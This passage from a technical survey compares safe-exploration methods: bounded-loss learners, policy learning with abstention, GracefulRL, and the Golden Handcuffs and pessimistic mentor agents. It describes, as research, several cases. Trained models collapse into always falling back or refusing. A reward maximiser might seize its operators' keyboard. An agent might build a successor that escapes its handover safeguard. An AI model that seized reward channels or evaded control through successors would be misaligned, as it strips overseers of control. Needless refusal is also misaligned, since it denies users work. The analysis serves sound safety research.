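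An insurer that can go bankrupt does not have that time. If it starts with a capital of 10, a single applicant could bankrupt it, because in a run of a million rounds the ball includes applicants on whom it would expect to lose almost 13. Shrinking the ball to a radius of 2 would reduce the largest expected loss per applicant to 1, but the learner would still lose about 115 on the applicants in a single bin at the edge before it stopped insuring them. For such cases, Liaw and Plaut suggest studying MDPs with traps. Their algorithm would be dangerous there, because it commits in every untried bin inside the ball.

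The model also excludes rare disasters on familiar inputs, because individual rewards may differ from r(x) only by noise with light tails, similar to a bell curve. For example, the insurer's typical customers cannot include one in a million whose claim is a million times the premium. Only an unfamiliar input can be catastrophic, and the learner can recognise it in advance by its distance from familiar ones.

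Liaw and Plaut list the assumption of independent inputs as another limitation. If a pandemic made all applicants unusual at once, the insurer would decline them and stay safe, but it might never earn anything again. They also note that real rewards may jump instead of changing smoothly. If expected claims rose suddenly at some threshold inside the ball, a single commitment could lose far more than L ln T.

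In SafeOpt and related methods, too low a value for the smoothness constant L can lead the learner to certify an unsafe state. Here the radius of the ball does not depend on L, but the possible loss within it does. If the designers believe that L is 1 when it is really 100, the learner explores the same ball, but a commitment at its edge can lose almost 1,400 instead of 14. The unit of distance matters for the same reason. The theorem holds in either unit, but a radius of 13.8 metres covers very different risks from a radius of 13.8 centimetres.

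The learner must know L, the size of the noise, and the horizon T. It can do without T by restarting with a doubled horizon whenever a run lasts longer than planned. Liaw and Plaut leave removing the other two requirements to future work.

### Abstaining after the data are in

In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoid the danger of experimenting by training the learner on a fixed set of records. Each record contains a description of a person, which of two treatments they received, and an outcome between 0 and 1. For each future patient, the learner either chooses a treatment or abstains.

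When the learner abstains, it receives the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus p. Suppose one treatment helps 52 percent of patients and the other helps 50 percent. If p is 0.05, abstaining counts as 0.56, which is better than either treatment. If the treatments instead help 80 and 50 percent, abstaining counts as 0.70, so the learner should choose the first treatment.

The algorithm uses half of the records to find the policy that would have done best and all others that would have done almost as well. For each of these others, it creates a version that abstains wherever the policy disagrees with the best one. It then uses the other half of the records to pick the version with the highest value, including the bonus.

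With n records and a bonus of p for abstaining, the regret per patient against the best policy that never abstains is at most on the order of 1/(pn), ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the policies. Without a bonus, the usual bound is on the order of 1/√n. For 10,000 records and a bonus of 0.05, these expressions are 0.002 and 0.01. The bonus helps because the learner no longer has to decide between treatments that are almost equally good, which would otherwise take most of the data.

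The learner earns a bonus for abstaining, but abstaining does not itself improve patients' outcomes. If the bonus is excluded from the final evaluation and the treatment is chosen by coin toss whenever the learner abstains, the guarantee returns to 1/√n. Sawarni and colleagues justify the bonus partly as protection against changes in outcomes. If outcomes may differ from the records by up to α, choosing one treatment risks losing α in the worst case, while tossing a coin between the two risks α/2. Maximising the worst-case outcome is then the same as learning with a bonus of α/2.

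They also replace abstention with an existing baseline policy, so the method becomes a way to improve on a fallback. The algorithm learns a policy for each of several bonuses and lets the baseline decide wherever that policy abstains. It adopts the first combination that beats the baseline on separate test data with sufficient confidence. In simulations, the method kept to the permitted error rate of 5 percent. With 1,000 records or more, it found improvements more often than the methods it was compared with. With 500 or fewer, a simpler method without abstention did better.

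The approach does not cover unfamiliar inputs, because it requires every treatment to have had at least a known minimum chance of being chosen for every kind of patient when the records were made. Whoever chose those treatments already took the risk of trying them, whereas Liaw and Plaut's learner has to decide whether to take that risk.

### When training leads to constant abstention

A learner can also abstain too much. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm gives up on a bin only after evidence of harm, but ordinary reinforcement learning has no such safeguard. For example, the agent in the maze experiment in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* could end up always taking its fallback.

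The paper gives a reward of 1 for success, c for the fallback and 0 for an error, with c between 0 and 1. If p_S is the probability of success and p_F that of falling back, the expected reward is p_S + c·p_F. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts and c is 0.4. Falling back earns twice the average reward of trying, so training makes the model fall back more often. With practice, it might have learned to succeed in 70 percent of its attempts, but it makes fewer and fewer of them. Once it falls back in 999 of 1,000 cases, it succeeds in only one case in 5,000.

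The paper proves that the training signal fades at the same time. Standard methods adjust a model to raise the expected reward, and the size of the adjustment is at most proportional to 1 − p_F. Rewarding the model for varying its actions did not prevent the collapse in the maze.

The proposed remedy, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity,

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E),

where p_E is the probability of an error. Suppose the model always falls back except for a success rate of 0.1 percent, and that rate doubles to 0.2 percent. With c = 0.4, the ordinary expected reward rises by only 0.0006, but the new quantity rises by about 0.42. The logarithm therefore keeps up the pressure to succeed even when success has become very rare.

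In practice, the algorithm makes several attempts at each task and gives more weight to rare successes. If 32 attempts include one success, 30 fallbacks and one error, the success has nearly 50 times the weight of a fallback before the algorithm subtracts the average weight. With the ordinary reward, the ratio would be 2.5. But if no attempt succeeds, the algorithm has no success to weight. In the maze with c = 0.8, even GracefulRL collapsed into always falling back with 16 or 32 attempts per task. It still succeeded sometimes with 64.

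The paper also tested the method on language models:

- **Competition mathematics.** A model with four billion parameters learned to solve problems or answer that it did not know. A sentence at the end of each problem set the degree of caution. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 percent compared with the boldest. Correct answers fell by only about 3 percentage points, but the model declined to answer more than 70 percent of the problems.
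- **Minesweeper.** Revealing a mine counted as an error, and running out of turns without hitting one counted as a fallback. With no reward for falling back, the model solved 67.4 percent of the puzzles and hit a mine in 17 percent. With c = 0.5, it solved 77.4 percent and hit a mine in 6 percent. A standard method with the same fallback reward never solved a puzzle and never hit a mine.
- **Unanswerable questions.** The mathematics model also faced questions from other fields, such as medicine and history, many of which had no reliable answer. Its score for abstaining in the right places rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, where 1 is perfect. A standard model of the same size scored 0.590.

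The improvement in Minesweeper is surprising, since more caution usually reduces success. The paper suggests that the fallback reward steers the model toward safer positions from which it can still finish the puzzle. Without that reward, the model gambled toward the end of the game, when a safe move that left the puzzle unsolved earned no more reward than setting off a mine.

Adjusting the fallback reward during training can instead make a model fall back too rarely. In another mathematics experiment, the reward always stayed below the model's current success rate. The larger of two models fell back in about 30 percent of cases at first, but after about 850 training steps it almost never did, and its error rate reached about 57 percent.

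The results on unanswerable questions suggest that a model can transfer caution to unfamiliar inputs, but they come with no guarantee like Liaw and Plaut's. GracefulRL also requires the model to make errors during training, because it learns from them when to stop. That is acceptable in a puzzle, where hitting a mine only ends the game, but not for a system whose errors do real damage while it learns.

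## Handing control to trusted policies in general environments

Liaw and Plaut's learner can measure how far an input lies from familiar ones, and its choices never affect the next input. An agent in the open world has neither advantage. Ebtekar and Cohen designed an agent called Golden Handcuffs for environments where the next observation and reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent may see only part of its surroundings, and the environment never resets. Its history grows with every step, so it never faces exactly the same situation twice and cannot build up a set of safe states. Instead, it treats a moment as novel if a short computer program can single it out.

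The designers give the agent one or more policies they trust, which Ebtekar and Cohen call mentors. A mentor can be a human operator or an AI policy. If it is a program the agent can run itself, it is a fallback policy, and the agent never has to query anyone. The same theorems apply whether the agent queries the mentor or runs the policy itself.

### A mixture of all computable environments

The agent doesn't know its environment, so it works with a weighted list of candidates. Each candidate ν is a program that reads the agent's actions and produces observations and rewards, possibly at random. If w_ν is the weight of candidate ν, the agent predicts with the mixture

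ξ = Σ w_ν ν.

After every step, Bayes' rule raises the weights of the candidates that predicted the result well and lowers the weights of the rest. The true environment, μ, must be one of the candidates.

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers all computable environments. It gives an environment described by a k-bit program an initial weight of 2^(−k), so a 20-bit environment starts with a weight of about one in a million. At each step, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the environments by their current weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI is optimal only on average over these environments, and that it stops exploring once it is certain enough about which one it is in.

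AIXI can therefore get stuck on a suboptimal policy. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct initial weights that make AIXI follow it. They give a high weight to an environment that gives no reward forever once the agent departs from that policy. AIXI could learn that it is not in this environment only by departing, which it does only if it expects very little reward from following the policy. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, cite this "dogmatic prior" as a notable case in which AIXI fails to converge to optimal behaviour.

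Golden Handcuffs is a variant of AIXI that deliberately uses the same kind of fear, but its agent fears novelty instead of departures from one arbitrary policy.

### A large loss that never comes

True rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ebtekar and Cohen expand the mixture to include environments where rewards can be as low as −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designers. The agent never receives a negative reward, but it cannot rule one out in circumstances it has not yet experienced.

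Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent is a robot that earns a reward of 0.5 per step by cleaning a corridor. Behind an untried door it could earn at most 1 per step. If the robot assigns probability q to a reward of −1,000 on every step beyond the door, it expects at most 1 − 1,001q per step from going through, which is less than 0.5 if q exceeds 0.05 percent. The agent's name refers to this imbalance, since an agent that already earns high rewards has little to gain from a change and much to lose.

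The fear fades in familiar circumstances because each step of ordinary cleaning that does not lead to a reward of −1,000 reduces the weight of the programs that predicted one. The designers could get the same effect by keeping the imagined rewards between 0 and 1 and compressing the true ones into the top of that range, between 0.999 and 1 when L = 999.

At each step t, the agent acts as follows:

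1. If a trusted policy is in the middle of a rollout, which is a fixed number of consecutive steps, it chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the highest discounted reward it can expect under the mixture, multiplied by 1 − γ so that the result lies between −L and 1. If the result is −1 or less, a trusted policy takes over for this step.
3. Whatever the result, the agent also starts a rollout with probability η(t). It draws one of the trusted policies at random and lets it act for H(t) steps.
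4. If no trusted policy is in control, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

With L = 1,000, a 0.2 percent chance that every future reward will be −1,000 is enough to trigger the safety handover in step 2. SOOPER also hands over control based on a prediction, but its designers have to define a cost and collect data about it, whereas Golden Handcuffs doesn't need a definition of harm.

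### What the random rollouts teach

If the agent handed over control only for safety, it would not learn what its trusted policies can do. A trusted policy might earn high reward through a course of action that the agent underrates. The random rollouts give the agent data about such courses of action without requiring it to explore on its own initiative.

Ebtekar and Cohen set η(t) = t^(−1/3) and H(t) = ln t / (6(1 − γ)), so rollouts become rarer but longer. The table applies these formulas with a discount factor of 0.99 and does not include safety handovers.

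| Step | Probability of starting a rollout | Length of the rollout | Share of steps under trusted policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| 10^6 | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 10^9 | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 10^12 | 0.01% | 460 | 4% |

At step one million, the agent's own planner acts for about 100 steps on average before the next 230-step rollout begins, so the trusted policies are still in control most of the time. This would be a heavy burden on human operators, but programs can do it without taking up anyone's attention. The agent does lose reward whenever the trusted policies are worse than its own planner.

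The rollouts have to be long because a trusted policy may get no reward for many steps and then get a lot. A 230-step rollout covers about 90 percent of the discounted future, and a 460-step rollout covers about 99 percent.

At each step, the capability theorem compares the agent with the trusted policy that would do best from the agent's current history onward, which may change from step to step. The gap is the amount by which that policy's value exceeds the agent's, or zero if it doesn't. If true rewards are never negative, the expected sum of squared gaps over T steps grows at most like T^(2/3) ln T. The expected number of steps with a gap above any fixed size therefore has the same limit on its growth. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is at most 10^8 steps out of 10^12, or one in 10,000.

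The proof uses a general property of Bayesian mixtures. On average, the squared errors in the agent's predictions of its own future sum to at most ln(1/w_μ) over the whole run, where w_μ is the initial weight of the true environment. If the agent misjudged what a trusted policy would earn, it would also misjudge its own future, because that policy might take over at any step. Such errors must therefore become rare. Once the agent predicts the trusted policies correctly, its planner chooses a plan that it expects to do at least as well as they would.

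The exponent −1/3 balances the total time spent on rollouts, which grows roughly like Tη(T), against the loss from misjudging the trusted policies, which grows roughly like 1/η(T)². With η(t) = t^(−1/3), both grow like T^(2/3). If η fell like t^(−1/2), the rollouts would take up only about √T steps, but the loss from misjudging the policies would grow like T, so the bound would no longer be sublinear.

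The constants are very large. The main term of the bound is

4(L + 2)² ln(1/w_μ) T^(2/3) / ε²,

where ε is the probability of drawing the trusted policy in question for a rollout. With ten equally likely policies, this term is 100 times as large as with one. Suppose there is a single trusted policy, L is 1,000, the discount factor is 0.99 and a 100-bit program describes the environment. The squared gaps cannot add up to more than T in any case, and the theorem improves on this only after about 2 × 10^25 steps. Doubling L multiplies that number by 64. An upper bound may greatly overstate the true losses, but Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments that would show by how much.

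The theorem also does not count past errors against the agent, because it measures both values from the agent's actual history. Protection against traps therefore has to come from the safety theorem and the trusted policies themselves.

### False alarms run out

A cautious agent could satisfy almost any safety requirement by handing over at every step. Ebtekar and Cohen rule this out by proving that the expected number of steps with a safety handover, over a run of any length, is at most

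L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w_μ).

For the 100-bit environment with L = 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.99, this is about 7 million steps, which is a large share of a short run, but that share approaches zero as the run gets longer.

The predicted value can fall to −1 only if the agent assigns a probability of at least 1/L to a negative reward, averaged over future steps with less weight on later ones. This probability includes the possibility that the environment stops producing rewards. Each time the negative reward fails to appear, the true environment gains weight in the mixture. That weight starts at w_μ and cannot exceed 1, so the number of false alarms is limited. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the agent can keep predicting a possible negative reward at the same future step for many steps before that step arrives.

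Discounting is essential here. Ebtekar and Cohen note that an agent's confidence that all future rewards will be non-negative may grow more slowly than any computable function. The agent usually becomes confident about the near future much sooner, and discounting makes the near future dominate the predicted value.

### Telling a driver where to turn off

The safety theorem relies on a measure called stopping complexity, introduced by Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) in *Universal probability-free prediction*. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, explain it using directions given to a driver on a long road. "Take exit number N" needs more digits as N grows, but "take the first exit after the first bridge" is equally short however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because a driver at that exit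 cannot yet know that the bridge is coming.

A program can read the agent's history from the beginning and stop at a particular moment without reading past it. The stopping complexity of that moment is the length of the shortest program that stops exactly there. For a cleaning robot, the first time it opens a window has a low stopping complexity if a short program can recognise an open window. An ordinary moment at step 7,348,201 has a high stopping complexity, because a program would normally have to contain that number.

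Andreev and colleagues show that fewer than 2^n moments in any history have a stopping complexity below n bits, because fewer than 2^n programs are that short and each can stop at only one moment in a given history. Even in an endless run, fewer than 1,024 moments can have a complexity below 10 bits. If a simple kind of event keeps recurring, later occurrences become harder to single out because the program has to count them, so the hundredth open window is less novel than the first.

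Ebtekar and Cohen work mainly with a related quantity, the probability that a program made of random bits stops at exactly this moment. Each k-bit program that does so contributes 2^(−k), so the probability is high when one of these programs is short.

### Why the planner is never first

Suppose a short program q stops at the present moment, perhaps because the robot has just opened a window for the first time. One can then write an environment program that behaves like the environment so far until q stops, and gives a reward of −L on every step after that. This program has predicted the whole history as well as the same program without the penalty, because q has never stopped before.

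The doomed environment is only slightly longer than its twin. It needs the program q and a fixed set of instructions for combining the two. If q has 10 bits and the instructions have 10, the agent must assign a probability of at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million, to a reward of −L from now on. Its predicted value is therefore at most

1 − (L + 1)/2^20.

If L is about 2.1 million or more, this is −1 or less, so a trusted policy takes over. Hopeful environments can't compensate for the doomed one, because the highest imaginable reward is 1.

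The same calculation applies to an action the planner is only considering. If the action would complete a novel event, its value is −1 or less. The planner acts only when it expects more than −1, so some other action must have a higher value, and the planner chooses that one.

The corollary gives a condition on L. Let E be an event that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action, and let K(E) be the length of the shortest such program. There is a constant C, which does not depend on the event or the environment, such that if

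L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent's planner never causes E before a trusted policy has done so. The designers need neither the program nor a definition of the event, only an upper limit on the program's length. The guarantee is also free of any failure probability, which sets it apart from most results on safe exploration.

The agent also hands control to a trusted policy if the outside world causes something novel. During the first flood the agent encounters, for example, a trusted policy would take over and could shut the robot down.

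An event counts as happening when the agent takes the action that completes it. This matters when harm is delayed, as when a robot loosens a valve that bursts a week later. Cohen discusses this problem for an earlier version of the agent in a forum post, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), and points out that "taking an action that will probably lead to the disaster" is itself an event that happens immediately. But a program that recognises such actions has to predict their consequences, so it may be much longer than one that recognises a burst valve.

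### The price of a longer description

Each additional bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the L that the designers need. An L of about a million is enough if K(E) + C is 20, but L has to be about 10^30 if K(E) + C is 100. The limit on safety handovers rises in proportion to L. In the earlier example with a 100-bit environment, the capability theorem would improve on the trivial bound only after about 10^188 steps. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of text, and a program that recognises serious harm to people from a camera's output would surely be far longer.

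A large L also blocks harmless actions. Besides the first occurrence of an event, the corollary covers later ones. The planner can cause the nth occurrence only if

n log²(n + 1) > L / 2^(K(E) + C),

with logarithms to base 2. Suppose the designers choose L to guard against a catastrophe that takes 40 bits to describe, while opening a window takes only 20. The right-hand side for the window is then 2^20, so the planner cannot open one until the trusted policies have caused about 6,500 openings. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, and its caution is greatest toward whatever is simplest to describe.

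Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that increasing L makes the agent more conservative. They say experiments are needed to find out whether designers can balance performance and safety in a way that suits real tasks.

If the trusted policies are short programs, the designers can choose E to be any action that none of these policies would take in the current situation. If L is large enough, the agent never takes such an action. This resembles a learner that reads a random fallback and chooses only from the fallback's possible actions, except that in Golden Handcuffs the agent avoids other actions because their unknown consequences might be very bad. A trained neural network usually takes millions of bits to write down, so this version of the guarantee suits simple rules better than learned policies.

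### Worst cases instead of large losses

Golden Handcuffs simplifies an agent that Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. That agent also has a mentor, which may be a human or a known safe policy. At each step it ranks the possible environments by their current weight, takes the highest-ranked ones until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across those environments. It does this without using imaginary losses.

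Suppose a robot has four candidate environments with weights of 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent. A shortcut through a courtyard would earn 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and nothing in the others, while the long way round always earns 0.5. With β = 0.85, the robot considers only the first two environments and takes the shortcut, whose worst case is 0.8. With β = 0.95, it has to include the third, so the shortcut's worst case is 0 and the robot goes the long way round.

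To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn there. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is zero. The agent is therefore likely to defer when the mentor may be much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero. In the limit, the agent's value is at least as high as the mentor's, but Cohen and Hutter give no rates, so the agent might take arbitrarily long to reach this level.

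The safety proof also uses a doomed copy of the true environment, in which reward stays at zero after the event E. If the copy is among the environments that the agent considers, an action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent avoids it or defers. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent never causes E before the mentor does, with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c w_μ),

where c is the weight of the doomed copy divided by that of the true environment. If c is one in a thousand and w_μ is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires β to be within 10^(−11) of 1. The more complex the environment is, the more pessimistic the agent has to be. Golden Handcuffs removes this dependence from the safety guarantee, though w_μ still affects how quickly the agent catches up with its trusted policies. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent could begin with a long period under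 the mentor's control, after which the true environment would have a much higher weight.

Even an extremely pessimistic agent does not simply copy its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, with a reward of 1 for heads and ½ for tails, and so averages 0.75. They prove that their agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β.

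It is unclear how far such an agent could surpass a human mentor in a complex environment. Cohen and Hutter suggest asking how often people overlook patterns that, on the evidence they have, are 99 percent likely to be real. They tentatively answer "very often", which would leave considerable room for improvement. But in the forum post, Cohen writes that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become particularly superhuman. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah raises the possibility that it would always defer and so be useless.

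### Matching the trusted policies instead of the best one

A guarantee of optimal behaviour in the limit would conflict with safety, because an agent that meets this standard in every computable environment must eventually try everything. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore aim only to match or outdo the trusted policies. Suppose a one-way door leads from a corridor to a better room. If a trusted policy sometimes goes through the door, the agent can end up in the room during a rollout. If none of them ever opens it, a large enough L keeps the agent in the corridor, even if the room would double its reward.

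Cohen and Hutter also doubt that optimality would be desirable. Designers can rarely express everything they want as a reward, and a strict maximiser might earn a high reward in ways they never intended. Cohen and Hutter illustrate this with an agent whose operators type its rewards on a keyboard. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well, that reward reflects the operators' satisfaction and that it reflects whatever someone types. An ordinary maximiser would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which is correct. An agent that considers the worst case would expect little reward from doing so, because the operators would be dissatisfied. They present this as an informal argument, not a proof.

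The same caution also rules out some valuable results. The planner cannot be the first to bring about an outcome that a short program can recognise and that requires better performance than any trusted policy can achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more capable or adventurous trusted policies could help, if formal verification can establish that they are safe.

That proviso is hard to meet, and the agent is only as safe as its trusted policies. A policy that is safe from the start of the run may be unsafe when it takes over from the planner or another trusted policy. Suppose two policies are each safe on their own. One heats a pan of oil and always watches it, and the other leaves the kitchen to clean the hall. Switching from the first to the second while the oil is heating could start a fire. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers still have to study how feasible it is for trusted policies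 never to cause a bad event when each inherits the others' past actions.

No computer can run Golden Handcuffs as defined, because its mixture over all computable environments makes incomputable predictions. Cohen and Hutter's version can be limited to environments and events that a program can process within a set time, but it would still be extremely slow. Ebtekar and Cohen cite recent work that attributes the success of deep neural networks to how well they approximate this kind of universal prediction. If so, existing machine learning techniques might be adapted to build something similar, but the theorems would not automatically apply to it.

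Finally, the agent might build a successor that lacks the safeguard. The planner chooses its actions as if no trusted policy would ever take over, so it has no direct incentive to prevent a handover. But if the agent has already built a successor for some other reason, a trusted policy that takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. The corollary would cover this case if a short enough program could recognise when the agent builds a successor. Such a program would have to distinguish a new agent from other software and machinery that the planner might legitimately produce.
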